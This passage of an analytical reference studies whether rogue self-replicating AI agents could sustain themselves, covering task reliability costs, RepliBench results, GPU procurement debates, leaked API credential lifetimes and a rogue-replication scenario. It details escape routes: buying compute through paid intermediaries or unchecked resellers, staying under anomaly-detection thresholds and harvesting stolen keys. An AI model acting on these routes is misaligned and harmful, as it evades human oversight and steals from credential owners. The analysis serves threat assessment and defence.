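With k = 1, this is Ord's formula. Hamilton estimated k at between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for people, who tend to become more reliable as they get to know a task. Both formulas fit the available results about equally well, but they give very different answers for long tasks, where there is little data. Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right.

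The table applies both to a model with a T of 16 hours and a k of 0.7. It assumes that the agent makes one call for each minute a person would need to do the task, that each call costs as much as a light agent's call on Opus 5.5 with caching, and that the agent starts again after each failure.

| Length of job | Cost per attempt | Chance of success, Ord | Cost per success, Ord | Chance of success, Hamilton | Cost per success, Hamilton |
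|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $24 | 71% | $33 | 65% | $36 |
| 40 hours | $118 | 18% | $665 | 27% | $439 |
| 160 hours | $470 | 0.1% | About $482,000 | 3.1% | About $15,200 |

At these prices, an agent could make a profit on a day's work that sells for $100, even if it fails a third of the time. For jobs that would take a person a month, the cost depends almost entirely on the agent's reliability. Halving the price of inference would halve the cost per success on the 160-hour job, but doubling T to 32 hours would cut it by about three-quarters in Hamilton's version and by almost 97% in Ord's.

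These figures assume that the agent knows when it has failed. A business normally pays a person to check the work, which can cost more than the model. If checking an eight-hour job takes one hour at $50, checking costs about $77 per success, compared with $36 for inference. Cheaper models don't reduce that cost. Checking is much cheaper when a computer can do it, such as by running a program's tests.

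An agent working alone could use a second model as the checker, but the two may make the same mistakes. If the checker approved all the good work and caught half the failures, about 79% of the eight-hour jobs that reached customers would be good. A customer who ordered ten jobs would have a 90% chance of receiving at least one bad one, and might not come back.

Setting up the business is also a long task. The agent has to create a website, arrange a way to receive money and find its first customers. If this is like a 160-hour job, the agent has about a 3% chance of success per attempt under Hamilton's version. Someone who launched 100 agents would spend roughly $47,000 on inference and could expect about three to succeed. The successful agents could then keep running by doing shorter jobs. This estimate assumes the attempts are independent, but copies of one agent would often fail for the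 same reason.

### What RepliBench measures

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, introduced RepliBench in April 2025. The benchmark breaks self-replication into separate skills, including passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing from a cloud company.

The scores have risen quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two leading models had passed 60%. The five best models were strongest at obtaining money and computing, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them.

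These appear to be AISI's newest published scores, and they are more than a year old. The later stages are probably easier for models now, judging by how well Claude Opus 4.6 did in Air and colleagues' tests.

A model that scores 60% on separate tasks would still be far from replicating reliably, because replication requires completing all the steps in order. If each of four steps had an independent 60% chance of success, the chance of completing all four would be 13%. An agent that can retry failed steps would do better, unless a failure alerts someone or gets its account closed.

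AISI describes the tasks as simplified versions of real ones and thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world at that time. A model that passes a simulated identity check might fail at a bank that compares a customer's face with a photo ID. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without being told. There was "not yet evidence" of models spontaneously trying to replicate, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

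Getting money once is also easier than making a steady profit. RepliBench is better evidence of whether an agent could open its first account than of whether it could still pay for it six months later.

Tools that let AI systems handle money are becoming more common. AISI examined more than 1,000 public connectors that give AI systems access to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let the system carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, rather than only read and analyse data. AISI did not measure how often anyone used them.

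### Whether anyone could stop an agent buying computing

Segerie thought an agent that could earn money, copy itself and adapt to avoid detection might be impossible to remove. His essay started an exchange in 2024 about where such an agent would be easiest to stop.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo didn't find the threat convincing. He argued that the agents would live at the margins of society, where they would constantly have to evade people trying to shut them down and keep up with AI companies that had far more computing power. An operation large enough to spend a lot of money would attract the police, and adding more agents would make it easier to detect. Ngo accepted that preventing agents from making money through crime would be hard, but thought "the 'paying for compute' part is relatively easy to stop".

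Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, disagreed with that last point. To cut off the legitimate supply, someone would have to control who could buy or rent ordinary eight-GPU servers. He imagined an agent whose model was large enough to need eight to twelve of these servers, and thought ordinary data-centre connections might be fast enough to link them.

Hjalmar Wijk described how an agent with money might get GPUs. Large numbers of untracked gaming and data-centre GPUs were already spread around the world, and many sellers and rental companies asked for very little identification. An agent could pay people to buy GPUs in shops, have online orders delivered through intermediaries, or recruit someone to set up a fake AI start-up. It could then place the machines in ordinary offices or with data-centre operators who asked few questions. Like hacker networks, dozens or hundreds of separate groups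 of agents, each with its own security, would be hard to eliminate completely.

However, Wijk thought governments could keep such agents out of most of the GPU supply, and he didn't expect the agents to get even 5% of it. He expected their position to get worse as countries controlled new GPUs more carefully. He also didn't claim that being able to survive this way would let agents take over or cause great damage.

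Ngo and Wijk disagreed less than it first appears. Ngo was mostly considering whether these agents could compete with leading AI companies, while Wijk was considering whether anyone could get rid of all of them. A population of agents that couldn't compete with those companies could still be a lasting nuisance.

Light agents need little computing. If Epoch AI's estimate of the capacity that companies are building is right, a thousandth of that capacity would be enough for more than 100,000 of them. Keeping agents away from 99% of the supply would prevent them from training a leading model, but a population of that size could still run.

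Some of the technical assumptions have also changed since 2024. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single GPU, so an agent no longer needs a model spread over several servers to do useful work. An agent with cryptocurrency can buy resold access from resellers who don't check its identity. These changes weaken Ngo's case that it is easy to stop an agent from paying for computing, though a single reseller or hosting company can still cut off many agents at once.

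### Identity checks on rented computing

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The companies would have had to collect details such as a customer's name, address and means of payment, and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

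The department had not issued a final rule when the Biden administration left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks rested mainly on an earlier order, which he had signed himself in January 2021, so they did not lose their legal basis in the same way. Without such a rule in force, each company largely decides how carefully to check its customers. One participant in the 2024 exchange said they had rented three servers, each with eight H100s (powerful data-centre GPUs), without any identity check.

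A rule like the American proposal would make it harder for an agent to open an account itself. The agent has no passport or registered business, so it would have to forge documents, steal an identity or pay someone to sign up. Paying someone would raise the amount the agent must earn to break even, and that person could later be a witness. But a flat fee would matter little to a large population. If 1,000 light agents shared an account that cost $500 to obtain, each would have to earn only 50 cents to cover its share.

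The rule would have less effect on other ways of getting computing. It wouldn't cover privately owned GPUs or foreign companies that don't resell American services. An American renting machines for an agent wouldn't be a foreign customer. Stolen cloud credentials would give access to an account whose owner had already passed the check.

Identity checks at sign-up would be more useful if the company also monitored how customers used their accounts. A new customer who verified one identity and then ran hundreds of similar agents day and night would be easier to investigate, and the company would have a real person to contact. If that person had sold their identity, the company could still close the account, and the agents would have to find another person before their hosting or model access ran out.

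## How long stolen access lasts and how many agents it could support

An agent running on a stolen credential stops when the credential stops working, unless someone supplies another. The number of agents that stolen access can support therefore depends on how many working credentials thieves obtain, how long each one lasts and how many tokens it provides in that time.

### How many AI credentials leak

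The largest count comes from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual report by GitGuardian, a company that searches code for exposed keys and passwords. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new exposed keys and passwords in code published on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, or about 3,500 a day, which was 81% more than in 2024.

Many of the leaked AI keys wouldn't run an agent. The fastest-growing types in GitGuardian's data include keys for search tools and databases that developers connect to models. But the company also found 113,000 new DeepSeek keys, and leaks of keys for the routing service OpenRouter rose almost 48-fold. Some of the overall increase may come from better detection, because GitGuardian added many ways of recognising AI keys during the year.

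*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes this kind of count as a vendor's measurement, not a census, because it depends on what the vendor counts as a secret and how it handles duplicates. A detected key may also not work. GitGuardian tested the secrets it found in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, and only 2,117 of 24,008 (8.8%) worked. If the same share of all the AI-service secrets worked, about 310 working ones would leak on GitHub each day. This is a rough guess, since many of the secrets in those files were for databases and search services.

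Websites also expose keys. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) examined the files that sites send to visitors' browsers and found 1,037 strings that looked like OpenAI keys, of which 181 worked. Many leaks happened when a build tool, which packages a site's code for publication, copied a private key into the public files. Scanning the original code would have missed these keys because they weren't in it.

Malware collects credentials directly from computers. In the second Shai-Hulud attack on npm, it gathered secrets from 6,943 machines, most of them servers that automatically build and test software. GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets in the stolen data, at least 3,760 of which still worked. GitHub tokens were the most common type. The company doesn't say how many of the working secrets were for AI services.

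Ordinary computers yield fewer API keys. On 2 August 2026, a seller released infostealer data from 5,871 infected machines for free on Telegram. Okta studied the data, which contained 24 working API keys for Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, or about one for every 245 machines. Sellers release free data to attract paying subscribers, so they may already have sold the more valuable keys.

Session tokens were more common. The collection included 561 for Anthropic, 164 of which had not expired. An unexpired token can still fail if the provider has logged the user out or the company accepts logins only from known internet addresses. A thief with a token for a personal subscription can use only as much as the plan allows.

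Thieves can obtain many keys at once by attacking software that handles them. According to KPMG's *AI's Emerging Threat*, attackers released a version of LiteLLM, the program for routing model requests, and their version stored every API key that passed through it. The genuine program was downloaded more than 95 million times a month.

Agents are another source of exposed credentials. GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in public OpenClaw workspaces within days of the project's sudden growth in January 2026. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that 101 agents had posted 572 strings formatted like API keys. Some were probably examples or fakes, but an agent could collect any real ones by reading the posts.

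### How quickly thieves try a new key

Some thieves test a key almost immediately. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy web servers that held fake configuration files with AWS credentials. Over six days, someone using Google Cloud machines took more than 50 of them. Twice, a machine tried to call Amazon's cheapest text model with a stolen credential ten seconds after the theft. The calls failed because the credentials had no permissions.

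The thief's script also requested the settings files of Claude, Cursor and other AI tools. It disguised its requests as coming from web crawlers that many sites allow, those of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies.

Keys on public sites take a little longer to attract attention. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment in which the security company Entro posted real AWS keys with restricted permissions on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. The first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average and 9 minutes at the fastest. One intruder checked how much the account was spending, and another listed the available models. Hundreds of attempts to generate text followed.

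Some of the earliest attempts to use leaked keys may be harmless, because security companies also test them. A researcher at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, posted AWS keys on GitHub and received alerts within minutes, but almost all the attempts came from one company. Entro's 17-minute average may include some security companies' scans, so a call to a paid model is better evidence that a thief has the key.

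### How long a leaked key keeps working

Most owners are much slower to revoke a leaked key than thieves are to use it. In *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, Leon followed 10,000 working keys that developers leaked on GitHub in autumn 2023, and 74% still worked after 31 days. Developers who did revoke a key usually did so within three days.

Keys can stay valid for years. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. The figure was 77% for secrets from 2025, according to GitGuardian's website. Companies often hesitate to revoke a key because they don't know which programs depend on it.

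Many leaked keys keep working even after their owners are warned. *Keys on Doormats* found that keys stayed on websites for 12 months on average. Within 14 days of the researchers emailing the affected sites, the number of keys exposed on their pages fell by half, but the number that still worked fell only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Many site owners removed the key from the page without revoking it, which doesn't stop thieves from using copies they already have. Of the 53 organisations that acknowledged a warning, 39 hadn't known about the leak.

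These studies cover many services besides AI, and they can't show how long a key lasts once a thief starts using it heavily. A heavily used key may last only hours.

### What shortens a key's life

Automatic scanning is the fastest defence for keys on public code sites. Since August 2024, GitHub (2024) has searched public repositories for Anthropic keys and forwarded them to Anthropic, which revokes them and tells their owners, so nobody has to notice a bill first. But this scan doesn't cover website files, infected computers or chat messages, and it recognises only key formats that GitHub knows. According to GitGuardian, protection for new AI providers lags behind their growth, which helps explain the DeepSeek leaks. *Keys on Doormats* describes a website owner who said they had scrambled a key so that scanners wouldn't flag it.

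A credential that expires automatically limits the damage even if nobody finds the leak. Identra's *Keys That Never Die* examined 20 types of credential and found that only seven expired by default. It found no documented expiry mechanism for OpenAI keys. Anthropic asks customers to choose an expiry date but offers "Never" as an option. Replacing keys every night would not stop the thief who tried one after ten seconds, but it would prevent that thief from using the same key for a month.

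Okta recommends OAuth, a login method that gives a program short-lived tokens. A protected store holds the longer-lived token used to renew them, but infostealers can sometimes take that too. A newer method ties a session to one device, so a stolen token won't work elsewhere. Chrome for Windows has supported it since March 2026, but each website must also add support.

Revoking a key may not end access immediately. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) reports ten trials in which deleted Google keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of around 16. Google's newer Gemini keys stopped working after about a minute, and its service-account keys after about five seconds. Google first declined to change the delay, then reopened the report in May 2026 as an urgent bug.

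A twenty-minute delay matters less for stolen inference than for other kinds of theft. At two million tokens a minute, a thief could use at most 46 million tokens in 23 minutes, enough to run 19 light agents for a day. The greater danger is that an intruder uses the delay to create more credentials. Leon cites research showing that a four-second delay at AWS was long enough to do this.

Anomaly detection compares an account's current use with its normal use. Auth0, which makes login software, warns that stolen keys often produce traffic that looks legitimate, and that a company must record its normal patterns before it can spot a change. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on models and ignores changes of less than 10%. A thief could spend about $330 a day without triggering an alert, enough to run 31 light agents on Opus 5.5, or about 4,800 on Haiku 5.5 with caching. As models get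 cheaper, the same spending supports more agents.

Rate limits restrict a thief even when nobody notices the theft. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer says someone used their key for about a month and sent over a billion requests. Google's system rejected 99% of them. The remaining 1% cost $6,909, or about $230 a day, enough to run 22 light agents on Opus 5.5.

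### The $82,000 Gemini bill

A spending limit can be an alert, which tells the customer that charges have reached a certain amount, or a hard cap, which stops further calls. A theft from a small company in Mexico shows how much the difference can matter.

In February 2026, a thief used a company's Gemini API key to generate images and text. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that the charges built up in 48 hours. The company had three developers and usually spent about $180 a month on Gemini. The account comes from a Reddit post by one of the developers.

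The thief spent about $1,700 an hour on average, and at that rate would have passed the company's usual monthly bill in about six minutes. An alert at that point would have helped only if someone had seen it. If it had gone unseen overnight for eight hours, the bill would have grown by about $13,700. A hard cap of $500 would have stopped the calls after roughly 17 minutes, or a little later if Google needed time to add up the charges.

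Google told the developers that customers are responsible for protecting their own credentials. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that the developers' company had received no reduction and feared that paying even a third of the bill could bankrupt it. A third would be about $27,400, more than twelve years of its usual bills. Neither report gives the final outcome.

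It is also unclear how the thief got the key. Truffle Security had found that Google used one key format to identify public websites and to control access to Gemini. For years Google had told developers that such keys were safe to put in public code. When a customer turned on Gemini, old public keys could gain access to it without warning. Some Reddit users suspected that this had happened to the Mexican company, but nobody has confirmed it.

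Other customers have had similar disputes. In zanbezi's forum post *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, a customer with an unrestricted browser key says Google refused a refund, classifying the charges as valid because they came from the customer's own project. Okta cites a $25,000 bill for a software architect and the theft of $600,000 in AI credits from a company that tests AI.

If victims have to pay for stolen usage, the provider loses little and may even earn money, as long as the victims can pay and remain customers. The victims have a much stronger reason to prevent theft, but they can't add a hard cap to the provider's billing system. If the provider had to absorb losses above a certain amount, it would have more reason to stop suspicious spending quickly, although some customers might then take less care of their keys.

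Providers have another reason to prefer alerts, since a cap can shut down a legitimate product that suddenly becomes popular. Even so, complaints and published research seem to have had some effect. A Google employee replied to zanbezi that the company had introduced spending caps for billing accounts. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* reports that Gemini now rejects unrestricted keys and that Google planned to stop accepting all the older keys by September 2026.

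### How many agents the credentials could support

None of these sources estimates how many agents stolen access could support. The formula below is this reference's own illustration:

N = k × T × q ÷ c

- N is the average number of agents
- k is the number of new working credentials a day
- T is the life of each credential, in days
- q is the number of tokens each credential provides a day
- c is the number of tokens each agent uses a day

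Suppose an operator gets ten new credentials a day and each lasts eight hours. The operator then has an average of 3.3 working credentials at any time. For q, the example uses 2.88 billion tokens a day, the quota behind Sysdig's 2024 estimate. A light agent uses 2.448 million tokens a day, so

N = 10 × ⅓ × 2.88 billion ÷ 2.448 million ≈ 3,900 light agents.

A continuous agent uses 60 times as many tokens, so the same credentials would support only about 65 of them.

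It is plausible that a heavily used stolen key would last eight hours. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) also reports eight hours of use in the theft that supplied Jet Night, though the victim may not have ended the access then. The quota is also plausible for a company account. Using all of it on Opus 5.5 would cost the owner about $12,400 a day, and the thief in the Mexican case spent more than three times as much. But most leaked keys probably belong to people and small companies with much lower limits.

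The table shows how the result changes with each credential's lifetime and the share of the quota that the agents use. It still assumes ten new credentials a day.

| Life of each credential | Light agents, full quota | Continuous agents, full quota | Light agents, 1% of quota | Continuous agents, 1% of quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 490 | 8 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 8 hours | 3,900 | 65 | 39 | 0.7 |
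| 3 days | 35,000 | 590 | 350 | 6 |
| 30 days | 353,000 | 5,900 | 3,500 | 59 |

Using 1% of the quota for 30 days supports almost as many agents as using all of it for eight hours. At 1%, the thief costs each owner about $124 a day on Opus 5.5 and has time to find replacement credentials. The largest numbers in the table are unrealistic, because full use for 30 days would cost each owner about $373,000 and few companies would fail to notice that.

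A hard cap cuts off a credential once spending reaches a set amount. This limits the owner's loss, but it reduces the number of agents only if the model is expensive enough for spending to reach the cap. With a $500 cap, each credential would pay for only 47 days of a light agent's use on Opus 5.5, so ten stolen credentials a day would support about 470 agents instead of 3,900. On Haiku 5.5, using the full quota for eight hours costs only $104, so the cap would have no effect and the operator could still run 3,900 agents.

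### Competition and sudden losses

An operator is rarely the only one using a leaked key, because many bots watch the same public sites. If a reseller finds the same key and uses 99% of its quota, the agents get the remaining 1%. The reseller's heavy use also makes the owner more likely to notice the theft, which shortens the agents' access.

The operator might also make more money by reselling the stolen access than by running agents on it. If stolen access sells for a tenth of the official price, each light agent on Opus 5.5 uses tokens that the operator could have sold for about $1.06 a day, so an agent that earns less than this is less profitable than reselling.

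The table gives averages, but the supply can be uneven. If ten credentials arrive at random times each day and each lasts eight hours, the operator will have none about 3.6% of the time, or roughly 50 minutes a day. If all ten come from one company each morning and the company revokes them together eight hours later, the average is still 3,900 light agents, but the operator could run nearly 12,000 for eight hours and none for the other sixteen.

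Jet Night's outages suggest that even an organised seller has trouble avoiding such gaps. Using credentials from different companies and providers makes it less likely that all the agents will lose access at once. It doesn't help if they all connect through one relay and somebody shuts it down, or if a provider recognises the agents' shared instructions and blocks every account that sends them.

### Agents that find their own credentials

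A population could support itself if its agents found new credentials as fast as the old ones stopped working. The number each agent would have to find is

credentials per agent per day = c ÷ (q × T).

If each credential has its full quota and lasts eight hours, light agents would need to find one for every 392 agent-days of running time, so a group of 392 would need one a day. Continuous agents would need one for every 6.5 agent-days. The population could grow if agents found credentials faster than this, and would shrink if they found them more slowly.

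Both types have to find another credential within about 18,800 model calls, the number each credential allows. If the credential lasted only one hour, they would have about 2,350 calls. With 1% of the quota for eight hours, they would have 188.

Whether agents can find enough keys depends on where they look. If they broke into computers the way Guan and colleagues' worm does and needed 500 API calls for each one, they would have to find a usable AI key on one in every 38 computers. Okta's sample had one working API key for every 245 machines, so these agents would run out of keys.

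Developers' machines and build servers are much better targets. The machines in the Shai-Hulud data would meet the condition if about 5% of the 3,760 working secrets were AI keys with a full quota. AI services accounted for 4.5% of all the secrets that GitGuardian found on GitHub in 2025. A similar share of the working secrets would be nearly enough if every key belonged to a large account, which is very unlikely.

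Agents don't have to use a model for most of the search, though. The script that raided hrbrmstr's decoys tried a fixed list of file names, which costs almost nothing. In September 2026, agents harvested thousands of credentials from a captured cloud account in less than six hours. If just ten of those credentials had given access to a model at the full quota for eight hours, they would have supported 3,900 light agents for a day.

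Timing may be a bigger problem than the average rate. An agent that loses its last key can't plan a search for another because it no longer has access to a model. To avoid this, it needs spare keys, a free or local model to fall back on, or an ordinary program that delivers new keys. If a central server delivers the keys, defenders can disable the whole population by shutting down that server, as with a traditional botnet.

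### The scenario of 100,000 rogue agents

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, May 2025) is a variation on *AI 2027*, a well-known story about very rapid AI progress. In this scenario, about 100,000 AI systems are copying themselves without human control by November 2026, rising to about 1 million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by the middle of that year.

The spread begins in mid-2026, when a developer releases an open-weight model that can replicate by itself. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others deliberately send out copies with cryptocurrency and a goal. About 70% of the copies try to earn money, 20% work on cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% try to cause destruction. The copies that earn money spend most of it on more computing. Governments can't remove every copy without closing most data centres, so they concentrate on the most harmful copies.

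Some of these conditions now exist. In tests, open-weight models can copy themselves to poorly defended machines, and people have given agents cryptocurrency and told them to support themselves. But there is little evidence that agents can earn enough to multiply. Sami earned $50 in 79 days. If each of the 100,000 copies needed one GPU at $2 an hour, rent would total $4.8 million a day, or about $1.75 billion a year.

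Nobody had published evidence of a population close to this size by mid-November 2026. The nearest claim, from the project's promoter, is that thousands of Automaton agents were running on their own. The self-copying agents that researchers have documented ran only in small experiments, with about 20 copies per run in Guan and colleagues' test. Google's case in September involved agents that a person had set up for a single attack.

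Stolen access alone would have trouble supporting 100,000 agents. If each credential had the full quota and lasted eight hours, light agents would need 255 new credentials a day, and continuous agents would need about 15,300. By a rough estimate, 310 working AI secrets leak on GitHub each day, but most probably have much smaller quotas. Infected computers and company break-ins would add to the supply, but resellers would compete for the same credentials.

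Model providers wouldn't necessarily notice a population this large. The 100,000 light agents would use about 245 billion tokens a day, or roughly 1% of traffic if providers together handle 20 trillion a day. Agents running open-weight models on their own GPUs wouldn't appear in providers' records. Either kind of agent would be harder to miss if it behaved as agents do in the scenario, where many commit crimes to pay for their computing and some attack power grids and ports. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence against 100,000 active criminal agents, but weak evidence against a few hundred that do very little.
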